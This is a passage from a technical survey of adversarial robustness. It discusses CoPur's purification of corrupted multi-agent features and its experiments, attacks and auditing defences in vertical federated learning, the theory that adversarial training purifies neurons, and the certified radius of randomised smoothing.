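where δ bounds the autoencoder's error on the true vector. At c = 0.9 this is 2.5δ, at 0.6 it is 10δ, and at 0.51 it is 100δ. For ten identical agents, one of them corrupted, the direct calculation in the previous section gave 0.79δ. The bound from c is about three times larger because it does not use the fact that the differences are spread evenly. If blocks are missing, c alone is not enough, since a difference could lie mostly in the blocks that did not arrive.

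### Why the constant is hard to compute

Liu and colleagues left computing c to future work. According to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, they could calculate it only in extreme cases such as identical agents. An algorithm exists for the simpler problem in which each agent sends a single number, but it is very slow, and they call extending it to blocks promising but non-trivial.

Ten agents form only 120 groups of three, which is few enough to check one by one. The harder part is finding, for each group T, the z that puts the largest possible share of Wz into T. If each agent sends one number, its size is either the number itself or its negative. Three corrupted agents then give eight combinations of signs, and each combination leads to a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. If each agent sends a block of 32 numbers, the block can point in infinitely many directions,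 so no finite list of cases covers them all.

It is much easier to show that c is too small, because one bad vector is enough. Liu and colleagues divided NUS-WIDE, a collection of web images with text, among four agents that send 60 numbers each. Requiring two blocks of Wz to be zero imposes 120 equations. If the outputs of W fill more than 120 dimensions, some nonzero Wz satisfies these equations. Its whole length lies in the other two blocks, and the longer of the two holds at least half, so c is at most 0.5 for even one corrupted agent. The outputs probably do fill more than 120 dimensions, because otherwise the last layer would be a tighter bottleneck than the autoencoder's 150-number code. The constant therefore probably cannot certify any of the attacks in this experiment. If one agent is also missing, the threshold falls from 120 dimensions to 60.

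However, a decoder with a low c may still be suitable. c is a minimum over everything that W could produce, but the decoder's earlier layers supply only some of the possible inputs to W. If the layer before the output is as wide as the output, W can normally produce every vector in the feature space, including those with only one nonzero block. In that case c = 0, even though the differences between the decoder's actual outputs might be spread quite evenly across blocks. The recovery condition itself is also strict, because it covers outputs for codes that no real sensor readings would produce.

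### What else the guarantee needs

The bound for an imperfect autoencoder also assumes that its error on the true features of the current input is at most δ. During an attack, the fusion centre does not receive those features. It can choose δ by measuring errors on clean data held out from training, but the error on a new input may be larger. For example, the first time a user rides a bicycle, the true readings may be unlike anything in the training data.

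If the error exceeds δ, the true vector does not satisfy the constraint and the proof fails. Δ may then be wrong, and one could not tell from the output. A larger δ reduces this risk but raises Δ. CoPur's program replaces the constraint with a fixed penalty and does not use δ, so the choice of δ affects only the guarantee.

The theorems also give no bound for the result if gradient descent stops at a local minimum that isn't global. As the previous section explained, the final value of the objective does not show whether this has happened, but the number of received blocks that the result contradicts sometimes does. If the autoencoder is perfect and the recovery condition holds for q corrupted blocks, only one possible clean vector can contradict q or fewer of the received blocks. A result in the decoder's range that contradicts q or fewer blocks must therefore be the true vector, and the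 search has failed if the result contradicts more than q. This test is less clear with an imperfect autoencoder, because every block will deviate a little and someone must decide how large a deviation counts as a contradiction.

The value of q is an assumption about the adversary. If more than q agents send false blocks, the theorems do not apply, and the fusion centre cannot determine with certainty from the features how many blocks are false.

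A guaranteed prediction also requires a smoothed classifier. Liu and colleagues did not use one for their reported results, so none of the predictions in their experiments came with a certificate. They had found that smoothing usually changed robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the purpose of smoothing here is to supply a certified radius, which robust accuracy does not measure.

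### The experiments of 2022

Liu and colleagues tested CoPur on two datasets, ExtraSensory and NUS-WIDE. ExtraSensory contains the phone and watch readings from the "sitting" example, divided among ten agents. They used one user's data, training on the first 1,721 samples and testing on the other 465, so the results do not show how well an autoencoder fitted to one person would work for another. In NUS-WIDE, two agents hold 360 and 274 image features, and two hold 500 text features each. The labels are buildings, grass, animal, water and person. They trained on 60,000 samples and used 1,000 test samples for targeted attacks and 10,000 for untargeted ones.

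The targeted attack used projected gradient descent, which changes the false block step by step in the direction that most reduces the classifier's loss for a label the adversary chooses. This adversary knows the classifier and the honest agents' features. The method normally limits the total change, but Liu and colleagues removed the limit because a hijacked agent can send anything. The target label was "grass" for NUS-WIDE and the opposite of the correct answer for ExtraSensory. The untargeted attack was feature-flipping.

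The CoPur paper compares CoPur with six other defences. Projection uses CoPur's autoencoder and classifier but not its search. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over 1,000 noisy copies of the vector, and an "oracle" version is given the locations of the false blocks and adds noise only to those. Randomised ablation votes over random subsets of agents, using two at a time when there are four agents and four at a time when there are ten. Adversarial training has two versions, one that attacks the whole vector during training and one that attacks a single randomly chosen block.

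The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the reported spread after ±. In every column the last agent sends false values. This agent holds text features in NUS-WIDE and the time of day in ExtraSensory. The flipping attack multiplies this agent's block by −10.

| Defence | NUS-WIDE, targeted | NUS-WIDE, targeted, one agent missing | ExtraSensory, targeted | NUS-WIDE, flipping, one agent missing | ExtraSensory, flipping, two agents missing |
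|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 40.4 ± 16.9 | 61.7 ± 15.6 | 60.1 ± 6.2 |
| Projection | 81.3 ± 1.2 | 70.7 ± 2.5 | 53.6 ± 35.7 | 52.1 ± 16.7 | 68.8 ± 8.2 |
| Randomised smoothing | 41.8 ± 6.3 | 5.1 ± 1.1 | 42.4 ± 17.9 | 62.8 ± 16.4 | 60.4 ± 6.7 |
| Smoothing, false blocks only | 48.7 ± 10.1 | 44.4 ± 9.3 | 42.0 ± 17.8 | 62.3 ± 12.2 | 60.4 ± 6.7 |
| Randomised ablation | 65.3 ± 5.3 | 60.9 ± 1.3 | 59.6 ± 27.5 | 73.6 ± 4.6 | 69.8 ± 11.5 |
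| Adversarial training | 8.0 ± 1.9 | 4.6 ± 0.3 | 19.8 ± 34.1 | 69.2 ± 5.6 | 68.7 ± 8.7 |
| Adversarial training, one block | 7.3 ± 1.2 | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 69.2 ± 5.6 | 60.7 ± 13.7 |
| CoPur | 83.7 ± 0.9 | 71.8 ± 2.0 | 79.0 ± 5.0 | 74.1 ± 2.3 | 80.1 ± 4.0 |

CoPur has the highest average in every column, but its lead varies widely. Under the targeted attack on NUS-WIDE, it beats projection by 2.4 points. When an agent is also missing, its lead is only 1.1 points, which is less than the spread of either method's results. In this test, therefore, CoPur's search adds little to the protection that the shared autoencoder and classifier already provide.

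Under the flipping attack with a missing agent, projection falls to 52.1%, below the average with no defence, while CoPur reaches 74.1%. This fits the argument that the error after projection grows with the size of the corruption. However, ablation comes within half a percentage point of CoPur in the same test.

The ExtraSensory results favour CoPur more clearly but are also noisier. Projection averaged 53.6% with a spread of 35.7, which suggests that it did well in some runs and failed almost completely in others. When the agents for audio and phone state are missing during the targeted attack, projection's average rises to 75.2%, against 81.1% for CoPur. Losing data should not help a defence this much, so chance may explain much of the 25-point gap in the table. CoPur's consistency across these tests is probably better evidence for it than the size of that gap.

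When nobody attacks, CoPur classifies 85.7% of the ExtraSensory samples correctly, compared with 83.5% for the undefended system, so purification does not visibly reduce accuracy there. Purification also makes little difference when blocks are missing but none are corrupted. Without the phone's accelerometer and the audio, the undefended system reaches 78.9%, CoPur 82.2% and ablation 82.4%.

The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* also compares the purified features with the true ones on 1,000 test samples from NUS-WIDE. It plots the distance between R(l̂) and R(l*), the quantity that Δ bounds in theory. CoPur's error is smaller than projection's on almost every sample. Any valid Δ for this system must be at least as large as the largest error measured, but these measurements can't prove that a given Δ is valid.

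To find the limits of the defences, Liu and colleagues increased the number of ExtraSensory agents that flip their features. CoPur's robust accuracy stayed very high with three false agents out of ten and dropped clearly with four, although it remained ahead of the other defences. They show the drop only in a graph. The previous section's dimension count allows only two corrupted agents for a linear decoder of this size, but that limit is for the worst possible attack, and this test used one particular attack.

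The choice of agents probably helped CoPur. The three agents hold the phone's state, readings of the surroundings such as light and air pressure, and the time of day. Liu and colleagues note that the phone's state is less useful than its accelerometer for predicting whether someone is sitting. In the tabulated tests, the accelerometer sometimes goes missing but never sends false values, though an adversary who could hijack any one sensor would presumably start with it.

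### An attack that leaves out the purifier

These robust accuracies depend on how well the attacks suit the defence. In the paper's formula for the targeted attack, the adversary minimises the classifier's loss on the false block as sent. The formula omits the purifier, which in the real system changes the block before the classifier receives it. If Liu and colleagues attacked each defence through its own classifier, adversarial training faced an attack on the whole defence, but CoPur faced one on its last stage only. As section 1 described, attacks designed for a specific defence have often reduced high robust accuracies to almost zero.

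An attack designed for CoPur could target the recovery condition. The adversary would look for a possible clean vector l′ that has the desired label and is close to the true vector l* on the honest agents' blocks. The compromised agents would then send their blocks of l′. With a perfect autoencoder, the purifier's objective is Σ_S ‖l′ᵢ − l*ᵢ‖ at l′ and Σ_T ‖l′ᵢ − l*ᵢ‖ at l*, where S is the set of honest agents and T is the set of compromised agents. If the compromised agents' blocks account for more than half of the total difference between l′ and l*, then l′ has the lower objective and purification returns it.

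Suppose there are only two possible clean vectors, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (11, 2, 2, 2, 2). The first is true, and the adversary controls the first agent. If that agent flips the sign of its value and multiplies it by 20, it sends −20. The summed distance from the received vector is then 21 for the true vector and 35 for the false one, so purification returns the true vector. If the agent sends 11 instead, the sums are 10 and 4, and purification returns the false vector. The smaller, more plausible corruption is more dangerous here, and neither of the attacks from 2022 searches for it.

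### Later attacks on split models

Later attacks on this kind of system mostly come from research on *vertical federated learning*, in which several companies hold different features of the same customers and use them in a joint model without sharing the raw data. Unlike CoPur's sensors, the companies' systems have no common owner, so any company may cheat, both during training and when the model is in use.

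In *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) study an adversary who intercepts messages to the server and can alter the features from a few clients at a time. The adversary must learn by trial which clients to choose. Yao and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the slot machine that pays best. Each possible set of clients is one machine, and its reward is the share of inputs in a batch on which the attack succeeds.

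After some warm-up rounds, the algorithm finds the set of clients with the highest average success among those it has tried often enough. It then drops every set whose best results average less than that. Each remaining set gets a random score centred on its average success, and the score varies less the more often the algorithm has tried the set. The adversary next attacks the set with the highest score. To find damaging values for that set, it adds random noise to the features and estimates a gradient from the changes in the server's answers, using up to 2,000 queries per input.

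Dividing FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, among seven clients gives 21 possible pairs of clients. The algorithm settled on clients 1 and 7 after about 140 rounds. Across six datasets, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label on 38% to 99% of inputs, and it worked much better through the best set of clients than through the others.

This adversary may change each number by only a fraction of the features' range. CoPur's theorems allow changes of any size, so they would cover the attack if their conditions held. CoPur's tabulated tests fixed the false agent in advance, so they did not include an adversary who chooses its targets. Yao and colleagues tried their attack against randomised smoothing, dropout (switching off random parts of the server's network) and projection through an autoencoder. Projection worked best but did not stop the attack completely. Yao and colleagues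 cite CoPur but did not test it.

*Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that does not need to query the server. The cheating party trains a substitute for the server's model on labelled images from a different source. It then designs inputs that push the substitute towards the desired class and reduce the influence of the honest parties' features. The reported success rate is 96.33%.

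An attack called VeFIT goes further in making false features look normal. In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider two companies. One, such as a bank that checks card payments for fraud, has the labels and makes the predictions. The other, perhaps a payment service, sells it additional features. The payment service follows the rules during training, but it can infer some of the labels from the gradients it receives and use them to train a substitute for the bank's model. It then alters its own feature extractor and computes one fixed change to add to all of its data. Both alterations minimise a weighted sum of two terms, the distance between the false and honest features and the substitute model's success in predicting the right label. The payment service does all this in advance, so the attack causes almost no delay when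 a payment arrives.

Huang and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the training labels and let it tamper with every input. Accuracy fell from 97.97% to 48.64% on credit-card fraud and from 66.99% to 34.67% on CIFAR-10. The average fall over four datasets was 34.49 percentage points. They then tampered with half of the inputs and tested three existing defences, VFedAD, P-GAN and VFLIP, but not CoPur. On average, the three detected only 29.28% of the false features, and about half of their alarms were correct. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since all three target attacks during training.

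### Two parties

CoPur's recovery theorem could not have helped the bank in any case. It requires q to be less than half the number of blocks that arrived, so with two blocks q must be 0. The recovery condition cannot hold for q = 1 either, because every difference would have to be both larger in the bank's block than in the payment service's, in case the payment service's block is false, and smaller, in case the bank's block is false.

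If the bank trusts its own features, only the payment service's features can be false, and only one of the two inequalities has to hold, the one that requires every difference to be larger in the bank's block. But then no two possible clean vectors agree on the bank's block, so the bank's features would completely determine the payment service's, and the bank would have no reason to buy them. CoPur needs redundancy between agents, while a company usually pays a partner for information it does not already have.

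### Auditing instead of recovery

Huang and colleagues propose VeFIA, a defence that doesn't need redundancy. It checks whether the payment service computed the features honestly, rather than repairing them. The check relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose calculations the machine's owner can't read or alter. Before training, this environment stores a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the payment service's data. Once the trained model has passed an accuracy test, the environment also stores a hash of the model.

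During use, the payment service computes its features on ordinary, fast hardware. The bank secretly selects some of these computations to be repeated. For the selected inputs, the trusted environment checks the data and model against the stored hashes and runs the first layers. A coordinator, which both companies must trust not to collude, runs the remaining layers. If the repeated result differs from the features the bank received, the payment service has cheated.

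Let N be the number of computations, K the fraction that the payment service tampers with, and W the fraction that the bank audits. The probability of catching at least one false result is

1 − C(N − KN, WN) / C(N, WN),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Unlike CoPur's recovery condition, this guarantee depends on numbers that the bank can largely calculate. It sets W so that the audit takes no longer than the ordinary computation.

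For the fraud data, this allowed an audit of 39.6% of 170,589 computations. At that rate, about 19 false results give a 99.99% chance of detection. Image models run more slowly in the trusted environment, so the bank could audit only 0.35% of 15,000 computations for CIFAR-10, or about 52. By the formula, 16.15% of the inputs would have to be tampered with for the same chance of detection.

Huang and colleagues summarise their results with a threshold of 5.4%, the average of measured values that range from about 0.01% to 11.21%. The highest value, for CIFAR-10, is also lower than the formula supports, because with 11.21% of the inputs false the formula gives a detection probability of about 99.8%, not 99.99%. The thresholds calculated from the formula are safer to rely on.

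VeFIA protects the bank against widespread cheating but does little to protect any single prediction. If the payment service falsifies one of the 15,000 image computations, the audit has a 0.35% chance of catching it. If the audit does raise an alarm, the bank can stop using the service and reclaim its fees, but it still doesn't get the correct features for the unaudited inputs.

The audit also requires a trustworthy copy of the data from before training. A watch's accelerometer produces its readings moments before the prediction, so no earlier copy exists. If someone fed false readings into a correct program, repeating the computation would give the same false features.

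## Feature purification as an effect of adversarial training

In CoPur, "feature purification" means cleaning each feature vector as it arrives at prediction time. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, use the phrase for something that happens only during training. They argue that ordinary training gives each neuron a useful pattern plus a small, harmful mixture of other patterns, and that adversarial training mostly removes the mixture.

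The meaning of "feature" also changes. Allen-Zhu and Li use the word for the weight vector of one hidden-layer neuron, which determines the inputs that activate the neuron.

### The assumed data and network

Allen-Zhu and Li assume a sparse coding model, in which each input combines a few items from a long list of hidden patterns:

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns of M are the patterns M₁, …, M_d, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The vector z holds the strength of each pattern. About k of its d entries are nonzero, where k is less than √d, and each nonzero entry has an absolute value between 1/√k and 1. The random noise ξ may have a larger norm than the signal Mz. The label y is the sign of Σ w*ⱼzⱼ, where the fixed weights w*ⱼ are all of similar size, so every pattern present affects the label.

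The network has one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b)].

Here ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ is the response of neuron i, and ReLU(t) equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron contributes only if the absolute value of its response exceeds the threshold b.

A linear classifier has no such threshold, so an adversary can flip its answer by adding a tiny amount of every pattern, with a total ℓ2 length of only about 1/√d. If each neuron responds to a single pattern and b is about half of 1/√k, these amounts don't affect the network's output. The network withstands any perturbation much shorter than 1/√k, the best any classifier can do on this data.

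### What ordinary training learns

Gradient descent does not find that network. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training reaches almost perfect accuracy on clean inputs, but leaves many neurons with weights of roughly the form

w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) Σ w*ₗMₗ, summed over all l ≠ j.

They call the second term a *dense mixture*. It arises because each training step moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label among the inputs that activate the neuron. The neuron's own pattern is present in nearly all of these inputs. Any other pattern is present in only about k/d of them, but it also correlates slightly with the label, so each step moves the weights towards it too, about k/d times as far.

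More data would not help, since the result holds even with infinitely many training examples. The damaging perturbation points along Σ w*ⱼMⱼ, which depends on the data and not on the network's random starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li use this to explain why an attack computed for one network often works on another.

### One neuron before and after purification

Let there be d = 1,000,000 patterns, of which k = 400 are present in an input, 210 with strength 0.05 and 190 with strength −0.05. Without noise, the input has length 1. If every w*ⱼ is 1, the strengths add up to 1 and the correct label is positive. Let b be 0.025. After ordinary training, the first neuron has the weights

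w = M₁ + 0.0004 (M₂ + M₃ + … + M₁₀₀₀₀₀₀).

If M₁ is one of the positive patterns, it adds 0.05 to the neuron's response, while the mixture adds only 0.0004 × 0.95 = 0.00038.

Now an adversary subtracts 0.00001 of every pattern from the input. This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.01, one hundredth of the input's length. Each of the 999,999 unwanted components lowers the response by four billionths, and because they all act in the same direction, together they lower it by 0.004. After purification, the weights are M₁ alone and the response falls by only 0.00001.

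The table also gives the output of a whole network with one such neuron for each pattern.

| | Before purification | After purification |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's response, clean input | 0.0504 | 0.0500 |
| First neuron's response, perturbed input | 0.0464 | 0.0500 |
| Network output, clean input | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Network output, perturbed input | −0.94 | 0.50 |

A loss of 0.004 in one neuron would not matter, but the same loss occurs in all 400 active neurons and flips the sign of the output.

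No other perturbation of length 0.01 can change the purified network's answer on this input. Such a perturbation changes each neuron's response by at most 0.01, which is too little to switch any neuron on or off, so it changes the output by at most √400 × 0.01 = 0.2. The same reasoning gives a certified radius of 0.025. Before purification, a perturbation of length about 0.0041 is enough to change the answer.

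Adversarial training removes the mixture by reversing the correlation that produced it. In clean data, the product of the label and a pattern's strength averages a little under one millionth. The attack shifts that strength by ten millionths against the label, so on attacked inputs each faint component correlates with the wrong answer, and gradient descent reduces it. The neuron's own pattern has a strength of 0.05, which the attack hardly changes.

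### The sizes of perturbation covered

Allen-Zhu and Li start adversarial training from an ordinarily trained network and prove that the weights change by only a small fraction of their total size. If training uses the fast gradient method, a simple one-step attack, the resulting network is robust to every perturbation in the ball, including ones this attack would not find. The radii in their theorems are as follows, where c, c₀ and c₁ are small positive constants.

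| Norm | Ordinary training fails at | Adversarial training succeeds up to |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1/k^(0.5 + 10c) | 1/k^(0.5 + c) |
| ℓ∞ | 1/k^(2 − c₁) | 1/k^(1.75 + 2c₀) |

"Fails" means the share of inputs an adversary can make the network misclassify approaches 100% as d grows, and "succeeds" means this share approaches zero. The ℓ∞ result also assumes a limit on how widely each pattern spreads over the input's coordinates.

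The proven ℓ2 gap is small, a factor of k^(9c), which is about 1.06 for k = 400 and c = 0.001. The main ℓ2 theorems cover k = d^0.36, or about 145 patterns per input if d is a million. By the calculation used in the example, purification would only double the radius at that k, compared with a sixfold increase at k = 400.

Simpler models cannot match the purified network's robustness. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that constant-degree polynomials and the neural tangent kernel, a linearised version of the network, misclassify nearly half or more of the inputs under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 1/k^100, even when a linear classifier separates the clean data perfectly.

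In their experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, had a clean accuracy of 93.9% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 raised robust accuracy to 45.7% from random starting weights and 46.0% from ordinarily trained ones, while clean accuracy fell to 71.6% and 73.7% respectively. These results support the decision to start from a trained network, but the robust accuracy is far from the near-perfect robustness in the theorems.

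To test the feature purification principle in deeper layers, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the lower layers of a robust network and retrained the rest, first ordinarily and then adversarially. For most neurons, the weights before and after adversarial training were strongly correlated. They stopped adversarial training once accuracy had recovered, because neurons may change too much in longer training and can swap places. The small size of the change therefore depends partly on when they stopped.

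### Robust pre-training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so it would help if one robust network could serve many tasks. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies a network whose hidden layer learns from a large initial dataset. Users then train only a new last layer for their own task. The data again follow a sparse coding model.

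Their central lemma estimates how much an ℓ2 attack of size ε raises the loss. The increase is about ε × |∂l/∂f| × N, where ∂l/∂f is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output and N depends on the hidden layer:

‖θ_present‖ ≤ N ≤ ‖θ‖.

θ lists the network's overall weight on each pattern, and θ_present keeps only the weights for patterns in the current input. If all these weights were 1 in the example with a million patterns, N would lie between 20 and 1,000. Robustness is highest when N equals the lower bound, which requires every hidden unit to respond to at most one pattern. A unit that responds to several patterns lets the adversary use patterns that are absent from the input.

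The lemma requires ε to be at most on the order of 1/(log d × √(m*k)), where m* is the largest number of patterns any unit responds to. This bound prevents the attack from switching active units off. The lemma also requires m* to be far smaller than d/k and each unit's nonzero responses to be similar in size. It therefore covers units that mix a few patterns about equally, not the faint mixtures of all d patterns that Allen-Zhu and Li describe.

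Xing and colleagues study networks with the lowest possible loss instead of following gradient descent. Many networks come close to the lowest clean loss without being purified, but in any network close to the lowest adversarial loss, almost every unit responds to at most one pattern. They extend the analysis to contrastive learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data whether two views show the same object, and find that the benefit of purification there comes from pairs that show different objects.

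They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. After adversarial pre-training with labels, the network reached 42.9% robust accuracy with an ordinarily trained last layer, compared with 49.5% when the whole network was adversarially trained. After ordinary pre-training, robust accuracy was 0.1%, and adversarially training the last layer raised it only to 10.9%. Most of the protection must therefore come from the hidden layers.

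### Does adversarial training also remove whole features?

According to Allen-Zhu and Li's principle, adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones. Li and Li (2024) reach a different conclusion in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. They model an image as patches, a few with a strong pattern, such as a cat's ear, and many with a weak one, such as fur texture. They prove that ordinary training learns mainly the weak patterns, while adversarial training suppresses these and learns the strong ones.

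In the simulation, the strong pattern occupies one patch with strength 2, and the weak pattern occupies fifteen patches with strength 1 each. Early learning speed depends on the sum of the cubed strengths, which is 8 for the strong pattern and 15 for the weak one, so the model learns the weak pattern faster. An attack that can change each patch by up to 1.2 can erase the weak pattern, but it leaves at least 0.8 of the strong one.

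Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found an even sharper effect in a toy network that compresses 100 numbers into 20 and reconstructs them. He multiplied 30 of the numbers by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak numbers at all four levels of sparsity he tested, including two at which ordinary training dropped none. The attack could move the input by roughly 1, a tenth of the input's average length, while no weak number exceeded 0.2.

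The size of the attack probably explains the disagreement. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that every pattern present has strength at least 1/√k and that the attack is smaller than this, so the adversary cannot erase any pattern and the network can keep them all. In the other two models, the adversary can erase the weak patterns, which makes them useless under attack. The theorems are compatible, but the principle is not a general law of adversarial training.

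Researchers also disagree about where the unwanted components come from. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so stores them in overlapping directions. As with dense mixtures, many small overlaps add up under a coordinated attack. In their toy networks, adversarial training reduced superposition, and the mean overlap in non-robust networks was about twice that in robust ones. Their evidence from a real image network is indirect, because nobody can measure superposition there exactly. A shortage of dimensions cannot explain the mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, where the patterns are perpendicular and there are more neurons than patterns, but real networks may have both superposition and dense mixtures.

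Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that ordinary training achieves the best possible robustness on some simpler data, such as well-behaved Gaussian clusters with linear labels. It may take a very long time to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove that a network with two neurons and two training points approaches the most robust solution at a rate of only 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the remaining distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

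### What the guarantee covers

Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems hold with high probability over the random starting weights and over training data from the assumed distribution, but they give no numbers for a network of a particular size. Because they describe a training process, they provide no certified radius for a given photograph or sensor reading. The radius of 0.025 in the example was calculated from known patterns and weights, but the hidden patterns in real data are unknown.

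*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, 2025) derives an exact certificate for a much simpler model, a linear classifier that uses sparse principal components, each computed from only a few pixels. If W is the matrix that computes the components and u holds the classifier's weights, the certified ℓ2 radius for a two-class problem is the absolute value of the score divided by ‖Wᵀu‖. Anyone with the model can calculate this radius for any input, but the formula does not extend to the nonlinear networks that Steunou also tested.

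None of these versions of feature purification covers missing inputs. The closest is RandomMask, a training method that hides random parts of the training inputs. Xing and colleagues discuss it as another way to purify neurons, not as a defence against missing data, and found that networks trained this way without adversarial training remained vulnerable to attack. The ℓ2 theorems can't easily provide a missing-data guarantee either. If ten agents supply equal shares of an input of length 1 and the fusion centre replaces one share with zeros, the input moves by about 0.32, more than ten times the purified network's radius in the example.

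### Repairing the weights of a damaged network

Purification can also mean repairing a model whose weights someone has corrupted. Lu, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Purification Of Contaminated Convolutional Neural Networks Via Robust Recovery*, assume that each weight has a fixed probability of receiving an error of any size. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only by adding multiples of patches from the training inputs. The true change therefore lies in a known subspace, and the method looks for the point in that subspace with the smallest sum of absolute differences from the damaged weights:

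minimise ‖Θⱼ − Wⱼ(0) − Aᵀu‖₁ over u,

where Θⱼ holds the damaged weights of neuron j, Wⱼ(0) its starting weights, and A the input patches. This is the principle behind CoPur's distance problem, with corrupted weights in place of corrupted blocks.

Lu and colleagues prove that convolutional networks with one hidden layer and non-overlapping patches can be repaired exactly with high probability. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a network far wider than the number of training examples. In that regime the weights stay close to their starting values, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's the trained weights become almost uncorrelated with the starting ones. The repair also requires the network's starting weights. It can remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training, but it does not protect the restored network from false inputs.

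## Randomised smoothing, and denoising the input before classifying

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input, records the classifier's answer, repeats this with fresh noise and returns the most common answer. If an adversary changes the input slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts only slightly, so an answer with a large majority remains the most common. Unlike adversarial training, this method gives a certified radius for each input, within which the returned answer provably stays the same. It works with any classifier but must run that classifier thousands of times.

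### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the original model f the *base classifier*. The *smoothed classifier* g returns

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest,

where ε is Gaussian noise, an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ for each number in the input. Let p be the probability of the most common class. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is greater than one half, g gives the same answer at every input within an ℓ2 distance of

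R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The radius is 0.25σ if 60% of the noisy copies get the same answer, 1.28σ at 90%, 2.33σ at 99% and 3.09σ at 99.9%. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it usually lowers p because noisier copies are harder to classify.

A slightly more general formula also uses the probability p_B of the second most common class:

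R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If one class has 60% of the vote and no other has more than 10%, the radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.77σ. Most programs use the worst case, p_B = 1 − p, which reduces this formula to the simpler one.

### Why the proof works for any classifier

Suppose the base classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies of x as "sitting", and an adversary moves the input a distance r to x′. The noisy copies of x and x′ form two overlapping clouds. We know what share of the cloud around x is labelled "sitting", but not which points have that label. In the proof, we look for the arrangement of those points that leaves the smallest possible share of "sitting" in the cloud around x′.

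At any point, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first depends only on how far the point lies in the direction from x to x′, and it grows in that direction. The worst arrangement therefore puts "sitting" on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x′, and another answer on the far side. (This step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) Along the line, the first cloud is an ordinary normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x to have a share p on its near side. Its distance from x′ is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, and the share of "sitting" around x′ is

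Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This exceeds one half exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64. At a distance of 0.3, "sitting" has at least 75% of the vote, and at 0.64 its share may fall to 50%.

A linear classifier has this kind of flat boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone. The proof requires only that f assign an answer to every point, whatever the network's internal structure, so smoothing scales to models far too large for methods that track values through each layer.

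### Estimating the probability from samples

No formula gives p for a neural network, so a program must estimate it. The program first draws a small batch of noisy copies to find the class the network probably predicts most often, then a much larger, separate batch of n copies to count how often that class occurs. If it occurs k times, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard confidence bound for proportions, gives a number that lies below the true p with probability at least 1 − α. The program uses this number in place of p, and abstains if the number is one half or less.

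When all n copies agree, the bound is simply α^(1/n). With n = 1,000 and α = 0.001 it is 0.9931, and since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, the certified radius is 2.46σ. If 990 of the 1,000 agree, it drops to about 1.98σ. Unanimous votes set a ceiling that rises slowly with the number of samples:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
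| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Choosing a smaller failure probability α reduces the largest certifiable radius comparatively little. With 1,000 samples, going from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it only from 2.46σ to about 2.2σ.

The failure probability covers only sampling error, and it applies to each certificate separately. Among 10,000 certificates at α = 0.001, up to ten may be wrong on average, and an adversary who can submit the same input thousands of times gets thousands of chances at a wrong certificate. The noise must also be fresh, because an adversary who knew the random numbers in advance could attack that particular set of noisy copies. The threat model in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) allows the adversary to know everything about the network, but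 not the random numbers that the defender will draw.

### Noise on features from several agents

A fusion centre can smooth its classifier by adding noise to the joined feature vector. This protects it against small changes, but the feature-flipping attack with an amplification of 10 moves a block lᵢ by 11 times its own length. With 1,000 unanimous samples, a radius that large requires

σ ≥ 11‖lᵢ‖ / 2.46 ≈ 4.5‖lᵢ‖.

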